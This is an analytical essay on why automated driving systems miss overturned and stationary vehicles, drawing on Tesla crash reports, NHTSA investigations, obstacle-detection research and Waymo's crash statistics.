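On 1 June 2020, a Tesla Model 3 hit a box truck that was lying on its side across two lanes of a motorway in Taiwan. Stumpf (2020), in *Autopilot Blamed for Tesla's Crash Into Overturned Truck*, gives the car's reported speed as 68 mph. The car struck the roof of the cargo box hard enough to move the truck several feet. Taiwan English News' *Tesla on autopilot crashes into overturned truck* reports that neither driver was hurt.

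The truck should have been easy to see. According to a Taiwan News article in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, the morning was clear and sunny, and the truck had been lying there for about nine minutes. Traffic camera footage described in Fox News' *Tesla smashes into overturned truck while on Autopilot, report says* (2020) shows another vehicle slowing and driving around it. The truck's driver was standing on the road to warn traffic and had to jump out of the Tesla's way.

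A simple calculation gives the distance the Tesla needed. If it travels at speed $v$, waits for a time $t$ and then brakes at a rate $a$, it stops after

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

At 68 mph, $v$ is 30.4 metres per second. Hard braking on a dry road is about 7 m/s², which gives a braking distance of 66 metres, and each second of delay adds about 30 metres. Suppose the driver or the car first detects the truck from 100 metres away:

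| Delay before braking | Distance needed to stop | Speed on reaching the truck |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66 metres | Stops in time |
| 1 second | 96 metres | Stops in time |
| 2 seconds | 127 metres | 43 mph |
| 3 seconds | 157 metres | 63 mph |

Increasing the delay from one second to two turns a near miss into a severe crash, and a third second removes most of the benefit of braking. A detector that recognises the truck only intermittently, or a tracker that waits for several matching detections, could easily cause delays this long.

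The Tesla braked, but too late. Stumpf reports that smoke came from its tyres about two seconds before impact. If the car decelerated at 7 m/s², it would have travelled 47 metres in those two seconds and slowed to 37 mph. At the same rate, it would have stopped in time if it had started braking 0.6 seconds earlier.

But the Taiwan News account implies that the car had already passed the truck's driver, who according to Stumpf was standing about 30 metres in front of the truck. The car could then have braked for only about one second and would have hit the truck at about 52 mph, a shortfall of 1.3 seconds. In either case, a modest improvement in the driver's attention or the car's detection would have prevented the crash.

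The driver told police that Autopilot, Tesla's basic driver assistance, was on and that he had expected the car to detect obstacles and brake for them. He also said he braked himself as soon as he noticed the truck. If so, the smoke does not show that the car detected it.

There is no known official finding on which component failed or whether Autopilot was on. The camera's detector may have missed the truck because of its pose. The car may instead have detected a large object but ignored it because it was stationary, as the Ford's cruise control would have done at that speed. The emergency braking system may also have required more evidence before activating. Distinguishing between these explanations would require the car's internal logs.

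Pose is a more plausible explanation here than in the San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes, because in bright daylight the camera was much more likely to recognise an upright truck. Yet Teslas on Autopilot have also hit upright trucks in daylight. Stumpf compares the crash with fatal collisions in Florida in 2016 and 2019, in which Teslas drove into trailers crossing their path. From the side, those trailers were long flat surfaces without the lights and number plate that a camera normally sees on a vehicle ahead. The roof of an overturned truck's cargo box looks much the same, so the shared problem may be an unfamiliar view of a truck, whether or not it has overturned.

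### The overturned truck in Fontana

A similar crash killed the 35-year-old driver of a Tesla Model 3 in Fontana, California. At about 2:30 a.m. on 5 May 2021, the car hit an overturned Mack truck on the 210 Freeway. According to ABC7's *Fatal Tesla crash on 210 Freeway near Fontana prompts investigation* (2021), the truck had overturned five minutes earlier. The Tesla also hit the truck's driver and a motorist who had stopped to help, and both suffered major injuries. The Fiji Times reported that the truck was blocking two lanes.

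Whether Autopilot was on is unclear. According to FOX LA's *Officials*, the authorities stated firmly that it was. In AP's *Officials*, the California Highway Patrol says only that the car "may have been operating on Autopilot", and the patrol's crash report, as The Fiji Times describes it, does not mention Autopilot. NBC DFW quotes NHTSA's announcement of a special investigation, which is not a finding that Autopilot was on.

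The Fontana crash is weaker evidence of a recognition failure than the Taiwan crash, in which the driver said he was relying on the system. The Fontana driver may have been steering the car himself in the dark, with only emergency braking as a backup. The Fontana crash does show that there may be little time for anyone to mark a wreck with flares or cones, so a car can't rely on them to detect an overturned truck.

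### NHTSA's analysis of Tesla crashes

The largest official collection of such crashes comes from NHTSA's investigation of Autopilot. The agency opened the investigation in 2021, after a series of Teslas on Autopilot hit emergency vehicles stopped at the scenes of earlier crashes.

NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) covers 16 collisions with emergency or road maintenance vehicles, all on motorway-type roads. In the collisions captured on video, an attentive driver could have seen the scene an average of 8 seconds before impact. Collision warnings sounded in most cases, and automatic emergency braking (AEB) intervened in about half.

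The cars that braked had therefore detected something, but too late to avoid hitting it. This fits a high braking threshold, but also a detector that recognises stationary vehicles only at short range. On average, Autopilot disengaged less than a second before impact, which left the driver almost no time to react.

The investigation later grew to cover 956 reported crashes. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) excludes 489 of these for reasons such as insufficient data, another vehicle being at fault or Autopilot not being in use. The remaining 467 include 256 that were mostly cars leaving the road, either on slippery surfaces or after the driver accidentally switched off the automatic steering. In the other 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person in its path. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) counts 14 deaths and 49 injuries in these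 frontal crashes.

For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver:

| Time visible before impact | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

The hazard was visible for at least 5 seconds in 59 crashes, more than half. At 68 mph, a car travels 152 metres in 5 seconds and needs 66 metres to brake to a stop, which leaves the driver 2.8 seconds to react. But in the 135 incidents for which investigators could determine the driver's response, 82% of drivers did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

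These counts do not separate crashes involving overturned or badly damaged vehicles from other crashes. The frontal category puts overturned trucks together with parked police cars, crossing trailers and pedestrians. NHTSA's examples include a fatal 2023 crash in Virginia, in which a Tesla hit the side of an upright tractor-trailer turning across its path, and a crash in which a child who had just got off a school bus was hit. The figures do show that Autopilot and its drivers together often failed to respond to visible hazards.

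The figures also don't give a crash rate. Tesla's cars generally report a crash automatically only if it sets off an airbag or a similar device, and airbags deploy in 18% of police-reported crashes. Other carmakers rely mainly on customers to report crashes, so NHTSA did not base its findings on a simple comparison between companies.

The agency found that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive, given how much of the driving it took over. In December 2023, Tesla recalled all its cars with Autopilot in the US, about two million, to strengthen the warnings to drivers. The recall did not address the detection of stationary vehicles, so even if the warnings worked perfectly, drivers would still have to respond to the vehicles the software missed.

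### Crash scenes in 2026

On 27 September 2026, a Tesla drove through road flares at the scene of a wrong-way crash in Simi Valley, California, and hit a fire engine and a firefighter, who was seriously injured. FireRescue1's *Tesla driver crashes into emergency scene, seriously injuring Calif. firefighter* (2026) reports that police arrested the driver for driving under the influence. Two days later, the authorities had not established whether driver assistance was on, according to *特斯拉司機涉酒駕 118公路撞上消防車* (2026) in the Chinese-language newspaper 星島日報.

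There is stronger evidence that driver assistance was involved in a crash in Fairfield, California, on 13 October. KQED's *After Sleeping Tesla Driver Crashes Into Patrol Car, CHP Investigates* describes police video of a Tesla speeding past flares and cones and into the back of a parked patrol car, seriously injuring the two officers inside. The driver, who was sober, told police he had fallen asleep while using Full Self-Driving (FSD), which is more capable than the Autopilot of 2020. His statement still needs to be confirmed with the car's data.

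If he was right, the software failed despite several clear cues and nothing unusual about the vehicle's pose. The flares and cones marked the closed lanes before the car reached the patrol car, so a system that recognised them could have slowed down without identifying the patrol car.

Driverless taxis also have trouble at emergency scenes. Moon (2026), in *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*, reports that in July NHTSA identified a pattern of this interference and demanded a solution from the companies. A driverless car can get in the way of an ambulance without hitting anything, so at a crash scene it has to work out which lanes are closed and where emergency crews need room, as well as avoid the stationary vehicles.

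## Detecting an obstacle without identifying it

A car can avoid an overturned truck without recognising it as a truck, as long as its sensors detect something large and solid in the lane. Several methods detect obstacles this way, and they should work well on overturned trucks because these are so large. They have more trouble with small or distant objects, and they can't provide everything a planner needs, so misclassifying a vehicle still matters.

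### Why collision avoidance needs no label

Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Verifiable Obstacle Detection*, state the argument mathematically. Suppose that at time $t$ the obstacles around a car cover the areas $O_1(t)$ to $O_M(t)$ of the road. The car, at position $x_t$, avoids every collision if it stays out of each area, which is the same as staying out of all of them combined:

$$x_t \notin O_1(t) \cup O_2(t) \cup \dots \cup O_M(t) \quad \text{for every } t.$$

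The formula does not use labels or separate one obstacle from another, so a detector that merges a wreck with the crash barrier beside it still gives the car enough information to avoid both. Bansal and colleagues conclude that a safety system needs only an obstacle's distance, within a known margin of error, and the line on the road that the car must not cross. They accept that labels help with predicting movement and planning manoeuvres.

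Three kinds of method try to supply this information:

| Method | Input | Output | What it learns from | Typical weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar obstacle detection | Lidar points | Surfaces that rise above the road | Nothing; it follows geometric rules | Flat debris, long range, fog and smoke |
| Occupancy network | Usually camera images | A 3D grid of filled and empty cells, often with labels | Grids that show which cells were really filled | Low contrast, thin objects, long range |
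| Open-set detector | Camera images or lidar points | Objects or points marked "unknown" | Ordinary scenes, sometimes with artificial unknown objects | Small objects, false alarms |

### Finding surfaces with lidar

Bansal and colleagues analysed Depth Clustering, an algorithm that separates obstacles from the road by geometry alone. It works upwards through each vertical column of lidar points and calculates the slope between neighbouring points,

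$$\alpha = \arctan\frac{\Delta z}{\Delta x},$$

where $\Delta z$ is the difference in height and $\Delta x$ the difference in horizontal distance. On a level road the slope is 0 degrees, and on the upright surface of an overturned truck it is 90. When the slope changes by more than a set threshold, here 10 degrees, the algorithm treats that point and those above it as part of an obstacle.

Because the rules are explicit, engineers can calculate in advance what the algorithm will miss. The main lidar in the Waymo Open Dataset has 64 beams spread over 20 degrees, so at 75 metres the beams are about 40 cm apart on average. A truck 2.5 metres wide is 2.5 metres high when it lies on its side, so about six rows of points fall on it at that distance. At 50 metres the beams are 28 cm apart, so an object 20 cm high may fall between two of them and return no points.

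The algorithm also treats a surface that rises at less than 10 degrees as road, so it could mistake a torn-off bonnet lying almost flat for road. It can miss objects narrower than about 17 cm at 75 metres, the limit of this lidar's range. Rain, fog, dust and smoke, including smoke from a burning wreck, can block the beams or reflect them before they reach an obstacle.

Bansal and colleagues tested the algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes from the Waymo dataset, with 7,565 labelled obstacles that the car could have hit. An automatic check counted 7,402 as detected. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that the algorithm had detected them all. In 153 cases the human-drawn box was too large or out of place, and in 10 the algorithm had split one vehicle into two.

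Zero misses is an impressive result, but it depends partly on the researchers' own judgement of the 163 doubtful cases. The 7,565 detections are also not independent, because the same vehicle appears in many consecutive frames. Even if they were, zero misses would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 1 in 2,500. The researchers measured only misses, not how often the algorithm reports an obstacle on an empty road.

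The range of such a detector limits the speed at which it can protect a car. A car travelling at about 29 metres per second (65 mph) can stop within 75 metres if it brakes at 7 m/s² after a half-second delay. At higher speeds it would need a longer-range lidar.

In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) tested the algorithm in simulation as a safety layer that overrides a neural network. They imitated a missed detection by recording the network's driving commands on an empty road and replaying them with an obstacle in the lane. The car hit the obstacle in all ten runs without the safety layer and stopped every time with it.

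The safety layer also stopped the car when it didn't need to. When the obstacle was in a neighbouring lane, an earlier version of the layer prevented the car from finishing its route in nine of ten runs. A new version used the network's lane detection to judge whether the obstacle was in the way, and prevented the car from finishing in three. In a different simulator, the researchers passed the obstacle's position to a planner that could change the car's route, and the car changed lanes in time to finish in 29 of 39 runs.

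The safety guarantee assumes working sensors, correct lane detection and obstacles that are stationary or moving away. An overturned truck that has stopped meets the last condition, but one sliding across the road may not.

### Marking which parts of space are filled

An occupancy network divides the space around the car into small cubes, called voxels, and predicts which are filled. It can describe shapes that a standard bounding box can't. A car leaning at 45 degrees appears as a sloping group of filled voxels, and an open door appears as a thin group sticking out from the rest.

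Many of these networks use only cameras. They extract patterns from the images, project them into a 3D grid and predict a label for each cell, such as "empty", "road" or "car". During training, they compare their predictions with a correct grid. In SemanticKITTI, a common research dataset, that grid comes from labelled lidar scans, so a network that uses only cameras on the road may still have been trained with lidar data.

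The network infers depth from images, so it can fail where they contain few clues. For example, the plain white roof of a truck's cargo box has little texture and a faint outline against a bright sky. Flat debris is also a problem, because if each cell is 20 cm high, a plank 5 cm thick fills only a quarter of that height. SemanticKITTI's labels reach only 50 metres, but a car travelling at 30 m/s and braking at 7 m/s² needs 64 metres to stop, even if it brakes immediately. Companies can train on their own longer-range data.

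The network also has to predict what is behind the visible surfaces. *ProOOD* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) fills these hidden regions with patterns typical of each class. This should work well for a familiar car, but if the network misclassifies the underside of a truck as a wall, it may also predict the hidden part incorrectly.

Unknown objects often receive a confident but wrong label. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, an earlier network labelled a piece of clothing as a cyclist. They added a score that marks cells as unknown when their features don't match any class well. On VAA-KITTI, one of the test sets of artificially inserted objects from *Out-of-Distribution Semantic Occupancy Prediction* (2025), this addition raised the main detection metric by 19 points. That metric measures how well the network detects unfamiliar objects. For braking, it matters more whether the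 network marks the cells as filled, which the earlier network did for the clothing despite the wrong label.

Tesla's Summon feature drives a car through a car park while its user controls it from a phone. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), one car using Summon hit a gate arm blocking a garage exit. In February 2025 Tesla updated Summon with a "high-fidelity occupancy determination network" to improve how the cars react to moving gates. An occupancy network is well suited to detecting gate arms because they are thin, change position and belong to none of the usual vehicle classes.

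In November 2025 Tesla also gave Summon object detections from a separate neural network. Evidently the company saw some benefit in using both occupancy and object detection, even in a car park. NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2026 because the incidents were rare and minor. There were 159 in millions of sessions, including 97 crashes, and no injuries. NHTSA gives no collision rates before and after either update, so the case shows how Tesla uses occupancy but not how well it works. The case is also weak evidence about motorways, where the car has to detect obstacles much farther away.

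### Detecting objects of no known class

Ordinary detectors have no label for unfamiliar objects and learn to ignore them, because training treats everything unlabelled as background. In *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) tried to correct this by adding an "unknown" class and training the detector on examples of it.

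The researchers asked ChatGPT for objects that would be unusual in a street, then used an image generator to paint them into 10,702 street photographs. The list had 90 kinds of object, including household items and animals. The generator sometimes painted another car instead of the requested object, so a second network checked each picture and corrected its label and bounding box. The researchers then trained an existing detector on these pictures.

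They tested it on photographs of real objects. Two of the test sets come from *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021): RoadObstacle contains obstacles on the road ahead, while RoadAnomaly contains unusual objects in pictures from the web. The third, LostAndFound, contains small items that researchers placed on roads. For comparison, an ordinary detector received credit for any box that matched an object, whatever its label:

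| Test set | Objects | Found by ordinary detector | Found after training on unknown objects | False detections, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle | 557 | 25.5% | 85.2% | 144 → 471 |
| RoadAnomaly | 731 | 60.9% | 57.3% | 6,772 → 1,222 |
| LostAndFound | 1,928 | 28.7% | 64.6% | 3,932 → 2,565 |

The detector improved most on obstacles on the road ahead, which are the most relevant to driving. But about half of its detections on the road ahead were false, as were two thirds of its detections on LostAndFound. A higher confidence threshold would remove some false detections, but also some correct ones.

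Adding the new class also made the detector slightly worse at detecting ordinary traffic. In a separate comparison, its AP fell from 42.8 to 40.6 for trucks and from 16.6 to 13.4 for trailers. A car encounters far more upright trucks than unknown objects, so even a small loss could outweigh the gain if no other part of the system compensates.

Lidar produced much weaker results in a harder test. *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues, 2025) used a 128-beam lidar to record objects such as a bucket, a chair and a computer monitor on real roads. Most were less than a metre high and returned fewer than 50 points on average. The best of five methods combined three networks of the same kind and treated disagreement between them as a sign of an unknown object. Its average precision was only 5.17 out of 100.

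To catch 95% of the points on unknown objects, this method had to flag 58% of all other points. According to *ReinSeg* (2026), which uses the same data, an average scan has about 99,000 points, 45 of them on unknown objects. The method would therefore wrongly flag about 57,000 points per scan. *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) shows that many of the method's false alarms are on roads and buildings.

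These tests are a poor guide to how well detectors find overturned trucks, because Nekrasov and colleagues deliberately excluded crashed vehicles and Ilyas and colleagues do not report them separately. An overturned truck is much larger than a bucket, which should make it easier to find. It also does not fit clearly into either the known or the unknown classes, so a detector trained on both might label it a truck, an unknown object or background. Only the background label would be dangerous. Nekrasov and colleagues note that networks often mistake large unknown objects for pedestrians or other vehicles, though "vehicle" would be correct for an overturned truck.

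### Predicting when a detector has missed something

A run-time monitor runs alongside a detector and warns when the detector has probably missed something. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) built a monitor for missed people and trained it on photographs labelled according to whether the detector, YOLOv8, had found everyone in the picture.

The monitor turns each photograph into two lists of numbers. One, $e_1$, comes mainly from the detector's internal calculations and the other, $e_2$, from DINO, a general-purpose vision network. It then measures how well they agree:

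$$s = \frac{e_1 \cdot e_2}{\lVert e_1 \rVert\,\lVert e_2 \rVert}.$$

Training pushes $s$ towards 1 when the detector has found everyone and lowers it when the detector has missed someone. If $s$ falls below a threshold, the monitor rejects the image as unsafe.

YOLOv8 found 64.3% of the people in 2,693 test photographs, and 84.5% of those in the photographs that the monitor accepted, at a false alarm rate of 5%. The monitor only identifies photographs in which the detector is unreliable. It doesn't find the people that YOLOv8 missed, so the car still needs a safe way to respond.

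Three methods that look for unfamiliar pictures scored only 65.1% to 65.5% in the same test, hardly better than no monitor. The detector can miss a person in an ordinary-looking picture and make no errors in a strange one, so a general warning about unfamiliar input is a poor substitute for predicting misses.

The monitor helped much less on six collections of unfamiliar pictures, such as sketches, cartoons and bad-weather scenes. It raised the share of people found only from 29.1% to 34.2% on average, and from 66.1% to 71.4% in bad weather. The paper's conclusion gives a figure of about 85% for unfamiliar pictures, which contradicts its own results.

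These were everyday photographs, not driving data, and a 5% false alarm rate would be high on the road. At ten frames a second, that is one false alarm every two seconds on average. A car could not brake hard each time, but it might slow down slightly or rely more on another sensor if the warnings persist. To extend the method to overturned vehicles, developers would need many pictures of overturned vehicles that the detector missed, and these are scarce.

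### What the planner still needs to know

Alcorn and colleagues argue that a self-driving car can't simply reject an unknown object, because it has to estimate "at least some attributes" of it to respond well and minimise damage. Their point exposes a gap in the mathematical argument, whose formula requires the car to stay out of the areas $O_i(t)$ at every future moment, while sensors measure only where the obstacles are now. The car has to predict where they will be, and how an object is likely to move depends partly on what it is.

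Suppose a car is lying on its side in the right-hand lane of a road with two lanes in the same direction. A self-driving car approaches in the left-hand lane at 20 metres per second (45 mph). Its lidar detects a stationary obstacle, and the planner finds a path that clears it by a metre. This plan would be reasonable if the obstacle were a concrete block.

But the obstacle is a wreck whose occupants are climbing out. At a walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, a person crosses the spare metre in 0.7 seconds. If someone steps out when the self-driving car is 20 metres away, and the car brakes at 7 m/s² after half a second, it hits them at about 36 mph. If the car had already slowed to 5 metres per second (11 mph), it would stop in just over 4 metres.

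The car therefore has to slow down before anyone appears. Slowing comfortably from 20 to 5 m/s, at 2 m/s², takes 94 metres, farther than the lidar that Bansal and colleagues analysed can measure. At that distance the occupants may still be inside, in which case even a perfect person detector would find nobody. The car has to infer that people may get out, which requires recognising the obstacle as a crashed vehicle.

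Once people are visible, the planner can get much of what it needs without identifying the wreck. A person detector can find them, although a lidar algorithm that groups neighbouring points may merge anyone touching the wreck with it. Tracking shows whether an object is moving now, but a stationary object such as a stray dog may start to run in any direction, unlike a concrete block.

The planner can stop behind a wreck using only the position of its nearest edge, but to drive around it, the planner also needs an estimate of how far the wreck extends, including the parts hidden from the sensors. If the system recognises the visible surface as the back of an articulated lorry, the planner can allow for many more metres of vehicle beyond that surface.

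Taha, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting What Matters*, propose replacing ordinary labels with "harmful" and "harmless". In their simulation, an object is harmful if enough of it lies in a zone ahead of the car. The zone turns with the steering and has a length of

$$\text{length} = 2v + d_{\min},$$

where $v$ is the speed in metres per second and $d_{\min}$ is a fixed safety margin in metres. An occupant standing next to the wreck but outside the zone would count as harmless until stepping into it. The zone also grows in proportion to speed, while braking distance grows with its square. At 30 metres per second the zone is 60 metres long plus the margin, but braking at 7 m/s² after half a second takes 79 metres. Taha and colleagues present the rule as a simplified first step and accept that harm also depends on what the object is.

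Labels can also prevent needless braking. A geometric detector can't distinguish an empty cardboard box from a concrete block of the same size, so a car that relied on it alone would brake equally hard for both.

The objection therefore holds for emergency braking but not for driving as a whole. A sensible design would pass every detected obstacle to the planner, even if its label were wrong or missing. It would use labels to decide how early to slow down and how much room to leave, and to predict what might happen next.

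### What additional sensors contribute

A car with several sensors may still detect a vehicle that one of them misses. How much this helps depends on whether the sensors fail at the same time. If each of two sensors misses a given kind of obstacle with probability $p$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses, then both miss it with probability

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p).$$

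If two detectors each miss 1 in 100 obstacles and their misses are independent, both will miss about 1 in 10,000. If their misses have a correlation of only 0.1, both will miss about 1 in 900, and at a correlation of 0.5, about 1 in 200.

The benefit also depends on how the car combines the sensors' results. If it brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle, it misses fewer real hazards but also brakes for either sensor's false alarms. If it brakes only when both report one, as some emergency braking systems do, it avoids most false alarms but fails to brake whenever either sensor misses a real hazard.

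Errors can be correlated even when the sensors work in different ways. Fog impairs both cameras and lidar. A camera network and a lidar network trained on upright vehicles may both fail on an overturned one. The three networks in Nekrasov and colleagues' best method had the same design and training data, and they often gave the same wrong answer with high confidence.

In their work on the safety layer, Bansal and colleagues recommend combining different algorithms or sensors because copies of one system share its faults. A camera network and a geometric lidar algorithm should work particularly well together for detecting an overturned truck, since the lidar algorithm is not trained on what trucks normally look like. Bansal and colleagues did not measure how strongly the errors of the two are correlated.

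Camera-only cars can't combine sensors in this way. They can run an object detector and an occupancy network side by side, as Tesla does in Summon, but both use the same images, so a blocked camera affects both. NHTSA describes two Summon crashes in which snow partly or fully blocked the view from the forward cameras. The system did not detect the blockage and drove into parked cars. Tesla responded in January 2025 with updates that better detect blocked cameras.

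Lidar also measures distance more reliably than cameras do. Its error grows roughly in proportion to distance, while the error of a stereo camera, which compares the views from two lenses, grows with the square of the distance. A single camera has no second view to compare, so it relies more heavily on what its network has learned. Lidar provides its own light, so it can measure an unlit wreck at night, when a camera may see very little.

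Cameras have far finer resolution than lidar, which helps with small or distant objects, and they also capture colour, brake lights and warning signs. A camera-only car could therefore recognise a distant wreck before a lidar would return enough points from it, if the car's network can process the unusual view correctly.

More sensors can't correct mistakes that the software makes after detection. The two Waymo cars that hit the towed pickup in Phoenix had cameras, lidar and radar, but their software wrongly predicted how the pickup would move.

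## Which recognition failures matter most

The recognition failure most likely to kill someone is a late or missed detection of a stationary vehicle in the car's own lane on a fast road, whether it is upright or overturned. Wrong labels and badly fitting bounding boxes are probably far more common, but they rarely lead to a serious collision unless people are standing near the vehicle.

One way to rank failures is to multiply four quantities:

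$$R = E \times p_f \times p_c \times S.$$

Here $E$ is the number of times a car meets the situation per billion miles, $p_f$ is the probability that the system fails when that happens, $p_c$ is the probability that the failure causes a collision, and $S$ is the probability that the collision seriously injures or kills someone. The result $R$ is the expected number of serious or fatal crashes per billion miles.

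### How often cars meet stopped and overturned vehicles

*Safety-Critical Learning for Long-Tail Events* counts stopped vehicles using roadside cameras near Munich. Its software identified 831,969 vehicles in 128 days of recordings. It found 3,748 standing in a driving lane and 138 on the shoulder, and registered 120 breakdowns.

About one vehicle in 220 was therefore stationary in a driving lane, but only one in 6,900 had broken down. Most of the 3,748 stationary vehicles were probably in traffic jams, although the paper does not say whether the count includes jams, and it reports no manual check of the counts. The total averages 6,500 vehicles a day, which is low for a motorway near a large city, so the software may have missed many vehicles.

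More drivers encounter a breakdown than the number of breakdowns suggests, because a vehicle that blocks a lane affects everyone who passes until it is gone. If each of the 120 breakdowns lasted 20 minutes, a broken-down vehicle was on this stretch for 40 of the roughly 3,070 hours recorded, or 1.3% of the time.

An overturned truck can block a road for a long time, but only the first few drivers approach it at full speed. Once traffic has stopped behind the truck, later drivers meet the back of a queue of upright cars, so exposure to the truck does not grow in proportion to how long it blocks the road.

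A rough estimate for overturned vehicles can start from the US average of one police-reported crash for every 530,000 miles driven. Suppose 2% of these crashes leave a vehicle on its side or roof, half of those vehicles block a live lane, and five cars approach each one at speed before traffic stops. A car would then meet one about every

$$\frac{530{,}000}{0.02 \times 0.5 \times 5} \approx 10.6 \text{ million miles}.$$

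The three assumptions are guesses, and the answer could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

Secondary crashes, which follow from an earlier crash, are easier to count. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had 55 secondary crashes with injuries over the 271.3 million miles that its driverless taxis had covered by June 2026. That is one every 4.9 million miles, and about 5% of all the injury crashes expected of human drivers on these streets. The estimate leaves out freeways, where high speeds make a second collision more dangerous.

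### A missed truck compared with a mislabelled car

Suppose a car on a motorway fails to detect an overturned truck in time, while a car in town gives a slow, damaged car the wrong label but the right position. All the inputs in this comparison are illustrative:

| | Overturned truck missed on a motorway | Damaged car mislabelled in town |
|---|---|---|
| Times met per billion miles | 100 | 20,000 |
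| Probability of failure | 5% | 10% |
| Probability that the failure causes a collision | 50% | 0.1% |
| Probability of serious or fatal injury in the collision | 70% | 1% |
| **Failures per billion miles** | 5 | 2,000 |
| **Collisions per billion miles** | 2.5 | 2 |
| **Serious or fatal crashes per billion miles** | 1.75 | 0.02 |

The injury probabilities roughly follow the NTSB's estimates for rear-end crashes. The wrong label occurs 400 times as often as the missed truck and causes almost as many collisions, but the missed truck causes nearly 90 times as many serious or fatal crashes.

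To reverse this order, the inputs would have to be wrong by a combined factor of about 90. That is possible, because two of them could each be wrong by a factor of ten. But one realistic change is enough to reverse it. Suppose the driver of the damaged car has got out and is standing in the road. If the planner treats the car as ordinary traffic and doesn't slow down, the probability of a collision might rise to 0.5%, and the probability of serious injury to 20%. The wrong label would then cause

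$$2{,}000 \times 0.005 \times 0.2 = 2$$

serious or fatal crashes per billion miles, slightly more than the missed truck. A label matters much more when it is the car's only reason to expect people on the road.

### Measuring an error by its effect on driving

Average precision (AP) doesn't account for whether a missed vehicle is in the self-driving car's path or how late a vehicle is detected. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 vehicles. Detector A misses 20 cars parked behind a crash barrier. Detector B detects only two vehicles late, but both are stationary in the self-driving car's lane, and B reports them at 50 metres instead of 150. B looks better because it finds 99.8% of the vehicles in good time, while A finds 98%.

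The order reverses if the ranking is based on how hard the car must brake to avoid a collision. At 30 metres per second, stopping within 150 metres takes a deceleration of 3 m/s², while stopping within 50 metres takes 9 m/s², which is more than hard braking usually achieves. Each of B's errors therefore makes a collision unavoidable unless the car can swerve. A's errors don't increase the braking required, because the car never had to brake for the parked cars.

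Another approach compares the planner's decisions directly. Researchers run the planner twice on the same scene, once with the true objects and once with the detector's output. If the planner assigns a probability to each path it might take, they can measure the difference as

$$D = \sum_k P(k)\,\ln\frac{P(k)}{Q(k)},$$

where $P(k)$ is the probability of path $k$ given the true objects and $Q(k)$ is its probability given the detections. This is called the planning KL divergence, and it is 0 when the error changes nothing.

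For example, suppose the planner can brake or continue, and gives braking a probability of 95% when it has the correct position of an overturned truck. If the detector misses the truck and the probability of braking falls to 2%, $D$ is 3.5. If the detector labels the truck a bus and the probability falls only to 94%, $D$ is about 0.001.

This measure captures changes in the car's plan but not how dangerous they are, so a false alarm that makes the car stop unnecessarily can score as high as a missed truck. The score also depends on the planner. For example, the cruise control in the Ford Mustang Mach-E is designed not to slow down for stationary vehicles at motorway speeds, so with a similar planner, missing a stopped car at those speeds would score 0.

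Averaging can also hide individual errors, since one error with a score of 3.5 among 10,000 scenes raises the mean by only 0.00035. Developers should therefore examine the worst scenes one by one and report results for stationary, overturned and damaged vehicles separately.

### Waymo's crash record

The largest public record of driverless cars is reassuring overall. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports the company's figure of 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. Waymo's own data includes a breakdown by type of crash:

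| Type of injury crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | about 1,023 | about 182 | −82% |
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

Waymo's advantage is smallest in rear-end crashes. These figures include crashes regardless of fault, so in many of the 88 crashes a human driver may have run into the back of a Waymo car, which better recognition would not prevent. Secondary crashes make up about 13% of Waymo's injury crashes and 5% of those expected of human drivers. Among crashes in which an airbag deployed, Waymo had 19 secondary crashes against an expected 30, but the difference is not statistically significant.

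Waymo has an interest in these results, but an independent study by IIHS, a research body funded by US insurers, broadly agrees with them. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and counts only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. By that standard, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The difference ranged from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

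### What a low crash rate shows about rare failures

A low overall crash rate is good evidence that a fleet rarely crashes in situations it meets often. At the illustrative rate above, Waymo's cars would have met about 5,400 slow, damaged cars. If even one in 100 of these encounters had injured someone, they would account for 54 injury crashes, nearly a third of Waymo's total. Such encounters are therefore unlikely to be a major danger in town.

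It is much weaker evidence about overturned trucks. If a car meets one every 10 million miles, the whole fleet would have met about 27. Suppose each encounter has a probability $q$ of ending in a collision. The probability of no collision in $n$ independent encounters is $(1-q)^n$, and it stays above 5% as long as $q$ is below about

$$q \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Even if the fleet had no collisions in 27 encounters, its true collision rate could still be about one in ten. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 encounters without a collision, or 30 billion miles, about 110 times as far as the fleet has driven.

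Such failures would also barely affect Waymo's headline 82.1% reduction. If one in ten of the 27 encounters had caused an injury crash, preventing those crashes would have raised the reduction only to about 82.4%. A rare failure would affect the figure for serious crashes more, because Waymo's cars had only about three, against 58 expected of human drivers. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has not driven far enough for a statistically meaningful comparison.

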